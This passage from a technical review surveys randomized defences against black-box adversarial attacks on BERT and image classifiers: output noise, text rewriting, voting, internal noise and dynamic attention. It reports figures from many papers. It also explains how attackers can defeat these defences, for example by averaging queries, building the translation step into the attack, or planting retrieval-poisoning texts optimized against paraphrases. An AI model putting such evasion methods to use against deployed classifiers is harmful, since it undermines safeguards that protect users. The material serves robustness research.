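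f(x + μu + νv_1) − f(x + νv_2) ≈ μ ∇f · u + ν ∇f · (v_1 − v_2).

The term with μ is the signal, with a typical size of μ‖∇f‖. The term with ν is the noise, with a typical size of √2 ν‖∇f‖. The gradient cancels when one divides them, so what matters is the ratio ν/μ. To this order of approximation, and with Gaussian directions, the attacker misjudges whether a step helps with probability

(1/π) arctan(√2 ν/μ).

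The chance of a wrong ranking is 4% when the defender's noise is a tenth of the attacker's step, 30% when they are equal, and 48% when the noise is ten times the step. It cannot exceed 50%, the error rate of guessing. Nguyen and colleagues derive a similar arctangent formula for noise added at a hidden layer. In their formula, the ratio of noise to step size is multiplied by how sensitive the loss is to that layer relative to the input.

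A numerical example from Byun and colleagues shows why even small noise can ruin the comparison. An attacker tries to estimate the slope of a function at 1.000 by querying the points 1.000 and 1.001. The defence adds 0.08 to the first and subtracts 0.03 from the second, so the model evaluates 1.080 and 0.971. For a function with a slope of 1, the attacker would calculate (0.971 − 1.080) / 0.001 = −109.

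Byun and colleagues' Small Noise Defense, with σ = 0.01 on pixel values between 0 and 1, cut the average success rate of six attacks on ImageNet photographs from 87.9% to 10.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.13% to 75.47%. Qin and colleagues object that such results overestimate how well small noise protects, because the attacker can take larger steps. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, an attack called NES almost never failed when its step size and the defender's noise were both 0.01. NES combines the results of many random steps, so it can succeed despite many individual misjudgements. However, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%, because the larger step made the estimated gradient less accurate.

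The formal theorems are weaker evidence than these experiments. Qin and colleagues prove that the chance of a misjudged step is at most 2L_0ν√d / |h(x)|, where L_0 limits how steep the loss can be, d is the number of pixel values and h(x) is the true change in the loss. They conclude that more noise misleads the attacker more often. But the formula only gives an upper limit on how often the defence works, and a higher limit doesn't prove that it works more often. Their bound on the number of queries an attack needs, which grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)², is also an upper bound.

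The same caution applies to their theorem on averaging. They infer that averaging has limited value because their bound on the attacker's remaining error keeps a term proportional to ν⁴/μ² as the number of repeats grows. But perfect averaging would remove the noise from the comparison, whatever the ratio ν/μ, and leave the attacker with a smoothed version of the loss that is no steeper than the original. As Qin and colleagues note, the attacker would then be optimizing the smoothed loss instead of the original one. In practice, averaging is limited by how many repeats the attacker can make.

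### Why small noise means something different for text

An image attacker can choose the step size, but a text attacker who deletes a word cannot control how large the effect is. In a ranking, the gap D therefore takes the place of μ, and D is often much larger than the differences an image attack relies on.

Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, measured those differences. They add independent Gaussian noise to the returned scores, as in the model at the start of this section. Between the two queries of a comparison, the score that the attacker was trying to raise changed by an average of only 0.0002 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00000005 on ImageNet. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is much larger than these changes but hardly affects clean accuracy. By the swap formula, an attacker would need about 27,000 repeats to get the sign of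 the average CIFAR-10 change right 99% of the time.

The same noise would rarely change the ranking in Chen and Liu's example. The gap between "year's" and "ex-wife" was 0.04, so with s = 0.01 the two words would swap only 0.2% of the time. The defender would need noise several times larger, which would be more likely to change predictions for ordinary users. An extremely overconfident classifier, like the one Raina and colleagues examined, is an exception because its importance scores are tiny.

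A follow-up by the same two researchers, *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022), proposes adding noise only when the classifier's highest score falls below a threshold, to spare ordinary users. Clean images rarely score that low, whereas an attack must pass through low scores to change the label. For text, this defence would often add no noise to the ranking. In the example sentence about the tedious film, every deletion left a score of at least 0.71, so with a threshold of 0.7 the attacker would get an exact ranking and encounter noise only while replacing words.

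### Bias instead of noise

Averaging works because independent errors cancel out, so it doesn't help against a defence that returns the same wrong score every time. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a defence for images. For each query, it computes how the logits depend on the input, then adjusts the returned scores so that the loss an attacker calculates from them slopes in a different direction from the true loss. The predicted class stays the same.

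The angle θ between the true and apparent gradients determines how often the noise misleads an attacker. For a very small step in a random direction, there is a θ/π probability that the two gradients give opposite answers about whether the step helps. Javeri and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form, which is more useful to a defender than an upper bound. But they must subtract a correction that grows with the step size and the number of pixel values, so the bound may guarantee nothing for realistic steps. Throughout one attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the mean angle stayed around 25° to 28°, which corresponds to an error rate of about 15% per step.

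With a budget of 1,000 queries, the defence cut the success rate of the Square attack, a random search, from 99.4% to 30.7% on CIFAR-10. The attack's success rate was 80.5% with noise on the input, 64.1% with noise on the logits and 47.3% with random logit scaling. On a vision transformer, whose architecture is closer to BERT's, the attack succeeded 33.8% of the time against the defence. AAA, an earlier defence that also distorts scores, but without randomness, did better there, with a rate of 26.7%.

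Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on the transformer. Averaging succeeded on 24.0% of images, and an attack that reverses direction whenever it gets stuck succeeded on 30.1%. Both did worse than the ordinary attack, which succeeded on 33.8%. Averaging has nothing to remove here and only wastes queries, and the reversing attack was originally a response to AAA. These tests are therefore little evidence of how the transformer would fare against an attacker who sets out to undo this particular distortion.

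The distortion also affects users who need the scores. The returned scores differed from the true ones by an average of 0.58, summed over all classes, compared with 0.11 for input noise. The extra computation also made classification take about 15% longer.

The bound from Javeri and colleagues doesn't carry over to word rankings, because they did not test text and deleting a word is not a very small step. A comparable defence for text would add a fixed error b_i to each word's importance score I_i. The attacker would then rank the words by I_i + b_i, and could not separate I_i from b_i by repeating the queries.

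## Randomizing the text after an attack and during it

A defence can also add noise by rewriting the text before the classifier processes it. Wang and colleagues tested four ways of doing this with BERT, each in two tests. In the static test, they attacked the undefended model, then rewrote the resulting adversarial examples once. In the dynamic test, they rewrote every text the attack submitted during its search. The four methods ranked in opposite order in the two tests.

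### Four ways to rewrite a text

Synonym replacement swaps a random 25% of the words for random synonyms from WordNet. Adverb insertion puts random neutral adverbs in front of verbs. Masked-model replacement hides a random part of the sentence and fills the gap with words that a language model predicts from the context. Back translation translates the text into another language and back.

Wang and colleagues illustrate all four methods with a sentence praising a "gorgeous, high-spirited musical from India". Synonym replacement changed "music" to "euphony" and "drama" to "theatre". Adverb insertion produced "exquisitely newly blends". Masked-model replacement changed "India" to "China". Back translation kept the meaning best, changing "exquisitely blends" to "combines" and adding "in an exquisite way" at the end.

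A random change may undo an attack in two ways. Wang and colleagues picture a finished adversarial example as lying just on the wrong side of the boundary between two classes, where a small change in any direction may move it back. The change may also remove one of the attacker's words. If an attack has altered two words in a 20-word sentence and the defence replaces five words at random, the defence has about a 45% chance of replacing at least one of the two. If the attack altered only one word, the chance is 25%. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) criticises random-noise defences for treating all words alike, although attacks concentrate on the most influential ones.

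### Results on film reviews

The texts came from SST-2, a collection of film-review passages that average 20 words. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy in per cent, first with the defence applied to finished adversarial examples and then with it active during the attack.

| Attack | No defence | Synonyms | Adverbs | Masked model | Back translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 92.6 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 91.5 |
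| TextFooler | 36.2 | 59.6 → 74.5 | 54.9 → 71.0 | 57.2 → 67.6 | 76.6 → 36.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.8 | 35.2 → 68.5 | 43.7 → 61.0 | 43.1 → 59.5 | 54.1 → 8.5 |
| DeepWordBug | 19.8 | 68.5 → 63.6 | 68.8 → 59.5 | 68.3 → 61.3 | 72.1 → 58.0 |
| SCPN | 71.8 | 81.8 → 80.8 | 82.8 → 79.5 | 82.2 → 81.0 | 81.9 → 72.8 |
| Average of the four attacks | 34.9 | 61.3 → 71.9 | 62.6 → 67.8 | 62.7 → 67.4 | 71.2 → 43.8 |

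When the text was randomized after the attack, back translation did best on average and synonym replacement did worst. When it was randomized during the attack, these two swapped places. Adverb insertion and masked-model replacement also swapped places, but they differed by less than half a point in each test.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a single rewrite invalidates more than half of all adversarial examples. Back translation recovered a net 63% of the accuracy that the attacks had removed, and the other three methods recovered 46% to 48%. Synonym replacement recovered only 29% against BERT-Attack.

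Back translation scored 8.5% against BERT-Attack, lower than the 11.8% BERT scored with no defence, but that difference may be chance. Three of the four back-translation scores in the dynamic test are multiples of 0.5, which would fit a sample of 200 texts. With 200 texts, a score of 8.5% has a standard error of about two points, which is too small for chance to explain the fall from 54.1%.

The DeepWordBug row provides little evidence about the four methods themselves, because a spelling checker corrected every text before the rewriting. On finished examples the methods scored within four points of one another, as one would expect if the checker produced most of the gain. *RTD-Guard* (2026) leaves character-level attacks out of its tests because spelling checkers often filter them easily. Wang and colleagues report no run with the checker alone, so the checker's share of the gain is unknown.

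### How the noise helped

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains in the dynamic test. Rewriting undoes some adversarial examples directly, and it also disturbs the scores that an attack uses to rank words.

The static test isolates the direct effect, because the attack had exact scores from the undefended model. Removing the attacker's words cannot fully explain this effect, since adverb insertion leaves every altered word in place and still raised accuracy on BERT-Attack's examples from 11.8% to 43.7%, more than synonym replacement did. This is consistent with finished examples lying close to the decision boundary, although the spelling checker may also have repaired some of them.

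The dynamic test shows that the noise also disrupted the two word-level searches. With synonym replacement, accuracy was 35.2% on examples that BERT-Attack had made against the undefended model, but 68.5% when BERT-Attack queried the defended model. So the search itself must have gone wrong, as it did against the overconfident DDi-AT model.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the search went wrong. Ranking probably accounts for only some of the 33-point difference, since BERT-Attack lost only about 12 points when it went through the words in random order in Li and colleagues' tests on pairs of sentences. Wang and colleagues did not run a clean comparison, which would give the attack an exact ranking from the undefended BERT and add noise only while it chose substitutes.

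Against DeepWordBug and SCPN, however, all four methods scored lower in the dynamic test than in the static one. DeepWordBug ranks words too, so noise in the ranking should have hindered it. One possible reason it still did better in the dynamic test is that the spelling checker is a fixed part of the defence, so an attack with access to it can look for misspellings that the checker misses or corrects to the wrong word. SCPN rewrites whole sentences, so it has no word ranking for the noise to disrupt, and each new paraphrase gives it another chance to cause an error.

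Wang and colleagues also trained versions of BERT on randomly rewritten texts, to accustom the classifier to the noise. For adverb insertion, this raised the average score on finished examples from 62.6% to 65.0% but lowered the score during the attack from 67.8% to 56.0%. For synonym replacement, it slightly raised the score during the attack, from 71.9% to 73.1%. Perhaps a classifier that has learned to ignore extra adverbs gives steadier outputs, which guide an attack better, but the same reasoning should apply to synonyms.

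### Why back translation failed

Wang and colleagues say that back translation collapsed because the translator is also a neural network, and an attack that queries the whole system can exploit the translator's weaknesses as well as the classifier's. A simpler possibility is that their back translation was not random. Their descriptions of the other three methods all include a random choice, but their description of back translation does not. Translation programs commonly return their most probable translation, so the same input gives the same output. If theirs did, the attack received consistent scores and was in effect run against a single model made up of the translator and classifier. The results against TextFooler (36.0% with back translation, 36.2% without) are what one would expect if that combined model was about as easy to fool as BERT alone.

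A comparison from another group supports the simpler account. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) tested their own randomized defence, RS&V, alongside a fixed one, FGWS. FGWS uses a frequency table to replace rare words with their most frequent synonyms, so it adds no second neural network that an attack could fool. On news items and a small convolutional network, FGWS averaged 77.1% on stored examples from five attacks but only 47.6% when the attacks ran against the defended model. RS&V, which replaces words at random, averaged 86.0% and 84.8% respectively. A fixed rewriting rule can therefore fail in the same way as back translation, even when there is no vulnerable translator. Wang, Xiong and He suggest that the attacker can get around FGWS by choosing frequent words from the start.

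Neither group tried choosing a random language or a random translation for each query, which would show whether the missing randomness or the translator's weakness matters more.

An attacker who knows about the translation step can also plan for it. In *Lost In Translation*, Bhandari and Chen (2023) ran six attacks on BERT and translated the finished examples into Spanish, German and French and back. On average, more than 66% of the examples stopped working after translation through at least one of the three languages. This figure overstates the protection a defender would get from using only one language. About half of TextFooler's examples still worked after translation through any single language.

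Bhandari and Chen then built the translation step into the attack, so that it kept a substitution only if the label was still wrong after the round trip. Three attacks modified this way kept 60% to 75% of their original successes, and all those examples survived translation through the languages the attack had checked. When TextFooler checked two of the languages, 67% to 74% of its examples also survived translation through the third, compared with about 51% for the ordinary attack. The modified attack had to change more words, 19.3% instead of 16.1% on short film reviews.

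Wang and colleagues' static test overstated back translation's accuracy against an attacker who ignores the defence by an average of 27 points, and understated synonym replacement's by 11. Because the errors run in opposite directions, a developer can't correct for them by discounting every static score by the same amount. A developer who chose among the four methods by static score would have picked the one that did worst in the dynamic test. The same paper's adaptive attack lowered accuracy further, so the dynamic scores don't show the worst case.

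### Rewriting only suspicious texts

Rewriting every text makes some ordinary texts harder to classify, so Wang and colleagues put a detector in front of the classifier and replaced words with synonyms only in texts that the detector flagged as adversarial. The detector is another BERT model, trained on original texts and on adversarial examples from DeepWordBug, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and SCPN. They also trained the classifier on randomly rewritten texts, so that it would be less likely to misclassify an ordinary text that the detector had flagged by mistake.

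On SST-2, in tests with equal numbers of normal and adversarial texts, the detector classified 89% to 98% of texts correctly for the four attacks it was trained on, and 87% to 96% for three attacks it was not trained on. However, each new attack made a kind of change the detector had been trained on, to characters, words or sentences. Misspellings were much easier to learn than synonyms. With 100 adversarial examples for training, a detector reached 95.0% accuracy on DeepWordBug but only 74.6% on TextFooler.

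The whole system hardly affected clean accuracy, except on pairs of sentences. The table gives results for TextFooler, averaged over three runs.

| Texts | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 36.2 | 72.3 |
| Short film reviews | 86.2 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 66.2 |
| Long film reviews | 92.4 | 92.3 | 12.4 | 89.2 |
| Pairs of sentences | 84.0 | 82.7 | 11.3 | 68.1 |

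On SST-2, rewriting every text with the same kind of training gave an accuracy of 91.8% on clean texts and 77.2% under TextFooler. Adding the detector raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 4.9 points. This drop makes sense because the attack receives exact scores for every text that the detector passes as normal.

An attacker could exploit this. In the earlier experiment where Wang and colleagues restricted TextFooler to texts that their detector missed, it still succeeded against an undefended BERT on 35.9% of the SST-2 texts that BERT had classified correctly. That leaves an accuracy of 92.6 × (1 − 0.359) ≈ 59%, well below the 72.3% in the table. For long film reviews, the same calculation gives 54%, compared with 89.2% in the table. The defended system does not rewrite texts that its detector misses, so an attacker who could run the detector would face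 nearly the same task. The comparison is rough, because the defended classifier was trained differently and the system might still rewrite some of the texts that the attack submits for its ranking. Even so, the table probably overstates the protection against someone who knows about the detector.

### Defences that let several versions vote

Wang and colleagues' four methods give the classifier one rewritten version of each text. Other defences give it several versions and combine the results. RS&V makes 25 copies and, on news items, replaces 60% of the words in each copy after setting aside the most frequent ones. It adds up the logits from all the copies and chooses the class with the highest total. If that class differs from the classifier's prediction for the submitted text, RS&V also flags the text as adversarial.

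Individual copies can be nonsense. In one copy of a text about a security flaw, "puts users at risk" became "blue users at risk", but the combined result was still correct. Combining 25 copies also cuts the noise in the score to about a fifth of its level with one copy. Directly undoing the altered words may therefore matter more to RS&V's good dynamic results than uncertainty in the search, which is the explanation Wang, Xiong and He give.

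Huang, Yang and colleagues extend the voting approach in *Word Level Robustness Enhancement* (2022). Their method, FPP, first replaces some words with synonyms that are more common in the training data, choosing at random but favouring the replacements that would make the text most typical. It then draws 256 variants with up to a quarter of the words changed, and returns the class with the most votes. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) hides 30% of the words in each of 11 copies and uses a language model to fill the gaps. *Reformulation is All You Need* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to produce a paraphrase, a summary and a back translation, then takes a vote among the three.

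These papers report the following accuracy under TextFooler. The attack limits and classifiers differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. None of the papers tests an adaptive attack.

| Defence | Texts and classifier | No defence | Static test | Dynamic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS&V | News, convolutional network | 24.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| FPP | Long film reviews, BERT | 16.5 | – | 93.5 |
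| MaskPure, averaged scores | News, BERT | 16.5 | – | 53.5 |
| MaskPure, winning class only | News, BERT | 16.5 | – | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o rewriting | News, RoBERTa | 4.7 | 79.1 | – |

(Wang, Xiong and He give the undefended figure as 24.8% in one place and 34.8% in another, but only the lower one fits their reported average.)

FPP relies on the observation that most random changes do no harm, even to a classifier that is easy to attack. For 97.6% of long film reviews, BERT correctly classified more than two thirds of the random variants. If a share p of the variants is correct, with p above one half, the probability that a vote among N of them goes wrong is at most

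exp(−N(2p − 1)² / 2).

With p = 2/3, about 207 votes bring this below 1 in 100,000. But Huang and colleagues measured p on variants of ordinary texts, while the vote is taken on variants of whatever text the attacker submits. An attacker can search for a text whose variants are mostly misclassified, and the formula does not rule out finding one.

In a test on 200 long film reviews, FPP classified 193 correctly, and TextFooler made it misclassify only 6 of those. On short reviews, FPP's accuracy under TextFooler was 82.0%, the same as that of SAFER, an earlier voting defence. Under swarm search, FPP's accuracy was 72.5% and SAFER's was 67.5%.

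MaskPure's results depend heavily on what the attacker sees. Suppose five copies give scores of 0.90, 0.76, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.16 for the first of two classes. MaskPure can return the average (0.726), the share of votes (0.8), or 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other. On news items, accuracy under TextFooler was 53.5% with averages, 69.3% with vote shares and 84.0% with the winning class only. The last two options always produce the same class for a given set of copies, so the rise from 69.3% to 84.0% must come from hiding information from the attacker, apart from random variation between runs.

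TextFooler ranks words by how much the model's score changes when each is deleted, so it can't rank them if every deletion returns a score of 1. A label-only attack doesn't use scores and would be unaffected. Gietz and Kalita acknowledge that majority voting misleads the usual greedy searches and that better attacks are needed, but they test only against the ordinary versions of TextFooler and DeepWordBug.

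Gietz and Kalita also gave MaskPure a certificate, adapted from RanMASK, which hides words without refilling them. At the masking rate they used against the attacks, the median certified change was one word. The calculation also uses an estimate in place of one unknown probability. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank search results, also with the aim of certifying them.

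The GPT-4o defence has the weakest test of the four, despite using by far the most capable model. Jiang and colleagues attacked the classifier, then rewrote the finished examples. Accuracy on DeepWordBug examples rose from 15.5% to 89.5%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 91.7% to 92.1%. A version using three small GPT-2 models trained to imitate GPT-4o's rewriting reached 74.0% on TextFooler examples. This static test cannot establish Jiang and colleagues' claim that the method is resilient to adaptive attacks, and back translation looked best in the same kind of test.

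Paraphrasing has failed an adaptive test in a related setting. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) examines attacks that plant a text so that a language model's search component will retrieve it. Paraphrasing the user's query typically reduced the attack's effectiveness by less than 10%. When the attacker optimized the planted text against several paraphrases at once, the attack worked as well as the original or better, even on paraphrases not used in the optimization.

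Some defences corrupt their input and then restore it. For images, researchers have tested these defences with adaptive attacks that compute gradients through the restoration step, but such tests are still largely missing for text classifiers. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) surveyed text defences of this kind, including MaskPure and the earlier mask-and-refill method it builds on, and found none that had been tested this way.

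## Adding noise inside the model

A defence that replaces words has little control over how far it moves the classifier's score, because each word is either replaced or kept. Adding noise inside the network gives finer control, because the defender can make the noise as small as they like. BERT turns each word into a vector and passes the vectors, called hidden representations, through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates a word's vector by mixing in the vectors of other words, using weights computed from the text. A defender can add noise to these vectors or weights without changing the words.

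Hoang and colleagues support this argument by testing two word-changing defences, SAFER and RanMASK, on an ordinary BERT with one random copy per query instead of the usual vote over many copies. RanMASK hides most of the words (90% on news items), and its accuracy under attack was 0%. SAFER, which swaps in synonyms, scored between 37.5% and 43.8% against three attacks, much like BERT with no defence (35.2% to 46.5%). Both defences were at a disadvantage in this test, because they normally retrain the classifier on altered texts as well as voting. Wang and colleagues' single synonym rewrite did far better, but it changed only a quarter of the words. So word noise can work without a vote, though the right amount is hard to find.

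### AdvFooler

In its general form, AdvFooler adds its Gaussian noise at every layer. If z_0 holds the word vectors and h_l is layer l, the network computes

z_l = h_l(z_{l−1} + ε_l), with ε_l ~ N(0, νI),

and returns the logits from the last layer. This takes a single pass, with no retraining and no list of the synonyms an attacker might use. The defender raises ν until clean accuracy has dropped by about 1%.

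The noise that misleads an attacker also makes some ordinary predictions wrong. If the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin M, and the hidden noise gives that margin a standard deviation of s, the model misclassifies the text on a single query with probability approximately Φ(−M/s). This is 0.1% when M = 3s, 2% when M = 2s and 16% when M = s. Under the 1% rule, the defender can therefore raise s until the model starts to misclassify the texts with the narrowest margins. If most ordinary texts have wide margins, the noise can disturb many importance scores (whose variance grows with ν) before it changes many predictions.

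The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack on AG News, a collection of short news items, and IMDB, a collection of long film reviews. The average number of queries is in brackets.

| Texts | Attack | No defence | AdvFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 36.8% (317) | 50.1% (701) |
| AG News | TextBugger | 35.2% (352) | 50.1% (819) |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 46.5% (338) | 53.4% (753) |
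| IMDB | TextFooler | 11.9% (439) | 49.1% (2,759) |
| IMDB | TextBugger | 9.2% (500) | 42.4% (3,261) |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 8.9% (367) | 40.7% (2,645) |

The gains on IMDB are more than twice as large as those on AG News. One likely reason is that the limit on changes is tighter for long reviews, so each wasted replacement lowers the attack's chance of success more.

These attackers took each noisy answer at face value, and an attacker who averages repeated queries is a harder test.

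AdvFooler lowered clean accuracy on AG News by more than the 1% rule allows. Accuracy on the full test set fell from 95.14% to 93.67%, a drop of 1.47 points, but Hoang and colleagues' table lists a drop of 0.53. They seem to have compared the defended model's score on the full test set with the undefended model's score on the 1,000 texts they attacked, which was about 94.2%, judging by their success rates. On IMDB the drop was only 0.24 points.

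RanMASK with its usual vote did better against TextFooler on AG News, with 54.6% accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 90.14%. When Hoang and colleagues retrained it to hide 30% of the words instead of 90%, clean accuracy rose to 93.50% and accuracy under attack fell to 24.1%. On IMDB, SAFER's vote reached 50.5%, slightly above AdvFooler, but SAFER took 1,772 seconds to classify the test set. AdvFooler took 77 seconds, about 2.6% longer than the 75 seconds for undefended BERT.

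The noise also did little harm to how well the confidence scores reflected accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 3.9% to 2.3% on AG News and grew from 6.3% to 6.9% on IMDB. However, a user who submits the same text twice will still see two different scores.

Attacks that paraphrase whole phrases also use the victim model's scores to choose among candidates, so noise can disrupt that choice too. Against one such attack, MAYA, noise raised accuracy on AG News from 4.8% to 21.0%, but the defended model still misclassified most texts.

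### How much noise, and where

As ν increased, accuracy under attack generally rose at first while clean accuracy hardly changed, but past a certain point both fell. This makes sense because strong noise causes errors by itself, and an attack can stop at the first wrong answer. Hoang and colleagues therefore advise using the largest ν that keeps the loss of clean accuracy small.

On AG News, adding noise to an early layer protected the model better than adding it to a late one, and adding it to all layers protected the model best.

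The position within each layer mattered even more on IMDB. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every text and classifies the text from the marker's final vector. In the main BERT results, noise was added only to this marker's attention output, which is narrower than the general algorithm suggests.

| Where the noise goes (BERT, IMDB) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
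| Input word vectors | 90.78% | 27.8% |
| Attention input, all words | 91.05% | 28.7% |
| Attention input, marker only | 91.76% | 25.6% |
| Attention output, all words | 90.82% | 30.2% |
| Attention output, marker only | 91.90% | 49.1% |

The best position beat the next by 19 points, far more than chance would explain with 1,000 texts, and it also had the highest clean accuracy. On AG News the same position led by only 1.1 points over noise on the attention output for all words, which scored 48.6%. That alternative's clean accuracy of 94.59% was nearly a point higher than in the main result, so it was arguably the better choice. A defender who moves AdvFooler to a new model can't assume the best position will be the same. For RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, the main AG News result came from adding noise to all words.

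Nguyen and colleagues tested the same kind of defence on images, and set the noise so that each version lost about the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19, an older convolutional network, noise on the input left 27.1% accuracy after 10,000 queries of the Square attack, while noise in hidden layers left 58.4%, with almost identical clean accuracy (94.92% and 94.93%). On a vision transformer, the gap was much smaller, 61.2% against 62.7%. Hidden noise is therefore not always much better than input noise, even when both reduce clean accuracy by about the same amount. BERT is also a transformer, so the VGG19 result is a poor guide to how BERT would behave.

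The layers differ because the loss is more sensitive to noise in some than in others. Noise in a sensitive layer misleads the attacker more often, as their arctangent formula implies, but it also lowers clean accuracy more. This drop is smaller when the layer is sensitive mainly for examples with wide margins, because the extra noise then changes few correct predictions. With the same ν in each layer of the vision transformer, accuracy after 1,000 Square queries fell from 77.3% for noise in layer 1 to 48.3% for layer 11, and the average gradient also fell. Noise in early layers protected the model better, as it did in AdvFooler, but a comparison at fixed ν does not show which layer gives the most protection for a given drop in clean accuracy.

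Internal noise also combines with adversarial training. FreeLB, like DDi-AT, trains a classifier on disturbed word vectors. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

| Texts | AdvFooler alone | FreeLB alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 50.1% | 49.9% | 63.2% |
| IMDB | 49.1% | 28.9% | 50.3% |

On AG News, combining FreeLB with AdvFooler beat either defence alone by 13 points. On IMDB, adding FreeLB to AdvFooler gained only about a point. Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger combined effect on a small image network, where accuracy after 1,000 queries from the Square attack was 32.5% with adversarial training, 37.6% with hidden noise and 77.8% with both.

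### Dynamic attention

A defence can randomly cut some of the attention weights instead of adding Gaussian noise. In *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023) observed that adversarial texts draw attention to the wrong words. They took texts on which TextFooler had fooled BERT and substituted the attention weights from the original texts. BERT then classified 91% of them correctly. A defender wouldn't have the original weights, so this result shows only that misdirected attention contributes to the errors.

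Their defence weakens whichever tokens (words or pieces of words) receive the most attention. In a transformer layer, each attention head t computes a table of weights

A_t = softmax(Q_t K_tᵀ / √d),

where Q_t and K_t are matrices computed from the hidden vectors and d is the length of their rows. The entry A_t[i, j] is the weight that token i gives to token j. For a text of n tokens, the defence then does the following in each layer:

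1. Add up the attention that each token receives, a_j = Σ_t Σ_i A_t[i, j].
2. Draw a whole number m at random between 0.1n and 0.2n, both rounded down.
3. Multiply the weights on the m most attended tokens by a factor β, leaving out special markers.

With β = 0, the setting for fully fine-tuned BERT, other tokens receive nothing from the masked ones in that layer. The masked tokens' vectors still reach the next layer through a connection that bypasses attention.

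In one product review, an attack had changed "Great" to "Grande", "Does" to "Ne" and "love" to "iike". The altered review had 36 tokens, so m could be from 3 to 7. In layer 22 of 24, the defence drew 7 and masked seven tokens, including "Grande". In layer 24, it drew 6 and masked six tokens, including a piece of "iike". The model then classified the review correctly.

Five possible values of m in each of 24 layers give about 6 × 10^16 combinations, but only the cut-off is random. In a 36-token text, the three most attended tokens in each layer are always masked, so part of the defence is a fixed rule. Shen and colleagues randomized the number of masked tokens because they found that masking a fixed number made attacks use more queries but did not lower their success rate.

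The random version did not reliably lower the success rate either. The table gives attack success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets, for the large version of BERT fine-tuned on Amazon product reviews. An attack counts as successful as soon as the model gives one wrong answer with a confidence above 0.6, although many of the texts that succeed fail when the attacker submits them again.

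| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 47.5% (379) | 38.1% (234) | 61.3% (696) |
| Dynamic attention | 93.1% | 52.9% (651) | 41.9% (321) | 55.3% (752) |
| Test-time dropout | 93.2% | 45.2% (745) | 35.8% (398) | 45.1% (820) |
| Both | 92.3% | 50.9% (656) | 43.9% (313) | 50.5% (754) |

TextFooler's success rate was 5.4 points higher against dynamic attention than against no defence. With 1,000 reviews, that difference is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. Shen and colleagues explain that a changing model is safe on a text only if it classifies the text correctly in every state it might take. To measure this, they made 500 noisy copies of each of 200 reviews and counted a review as robust only if the model classified every copy correctly. Dynamic attention kept 98% of the original model's robustness on average,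 whereas dropout kept 83%.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because dropout lost more robustness by this measure and still had lower attack success rates. Its noise must have interfered with the attack's search enough to make up for the loss.

Results on other texts varied widely. On Enron e-mails, where the classifier detects spam, dynamic attention cut TextFooler's success rate from 44.0% to 16.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. On tweets, the success rate rose from 41.7% to 45.3%. The e-mails were evidently far longer, since TextFooler needed 1,707 queries per e-mail and only 116 per tweet. AdvFooler also helped more on long texts than on short ones, but neither paper varied length alone.

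### Leaving dropout on

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's hidden values to zero so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off once training ends. Defensive dropout, proposed in 2018, leaves it on. Shen and colleagues used defensive dropout with a rate of 10% as their main comparison.

Dropout is a cruder kind of noise than AdvFooler's. The usual version sets each value to zero with probability 0.1 and divides the rest by 0.9. A value *a* therefore keeps its mean but has a standard deviation of *a* × √(0.1/0.9) = *a*/3, so larger values get more noise. The model still classifies ordinary inputs well because it was trained with the same noise. Its clean accuracy on Amazon reviews was 93.2%, slightly above the undefended model's 93.0%.

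In Shen and colleagues' main tests, dropout defended against TextFooler better than dynamic attention did on four of the six combinations of model and dataset. These included fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews and on Enron e-mails, and also GPT-2, where TextFooler's success rate was 54.8% with dropout, 78.7% with dynamic attention and 75.9% with neither.

The noise in the scores may explain this. When Shen and colleagues submitted each ordinary Amazon review 100 times, the standard deviation of the confidence averaged about 0.03 under either defence. By the swap formula, noise of that size would swap the ranks of two words whose importance scores differ by 0.1 only about 1% of the time. On finished TextFooler examples, however, the standard deviation was 0.10 for dynamic attention and 0.37 for dropout. The noise therefore seems to grow as the attack pushes a text towards the decision boundary,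 so it would disturb the choice of substitutes more than the initial ranking. Dropout would disturb that choice more than dynamic attention, but its larger noise also makes the final answer less predictable.

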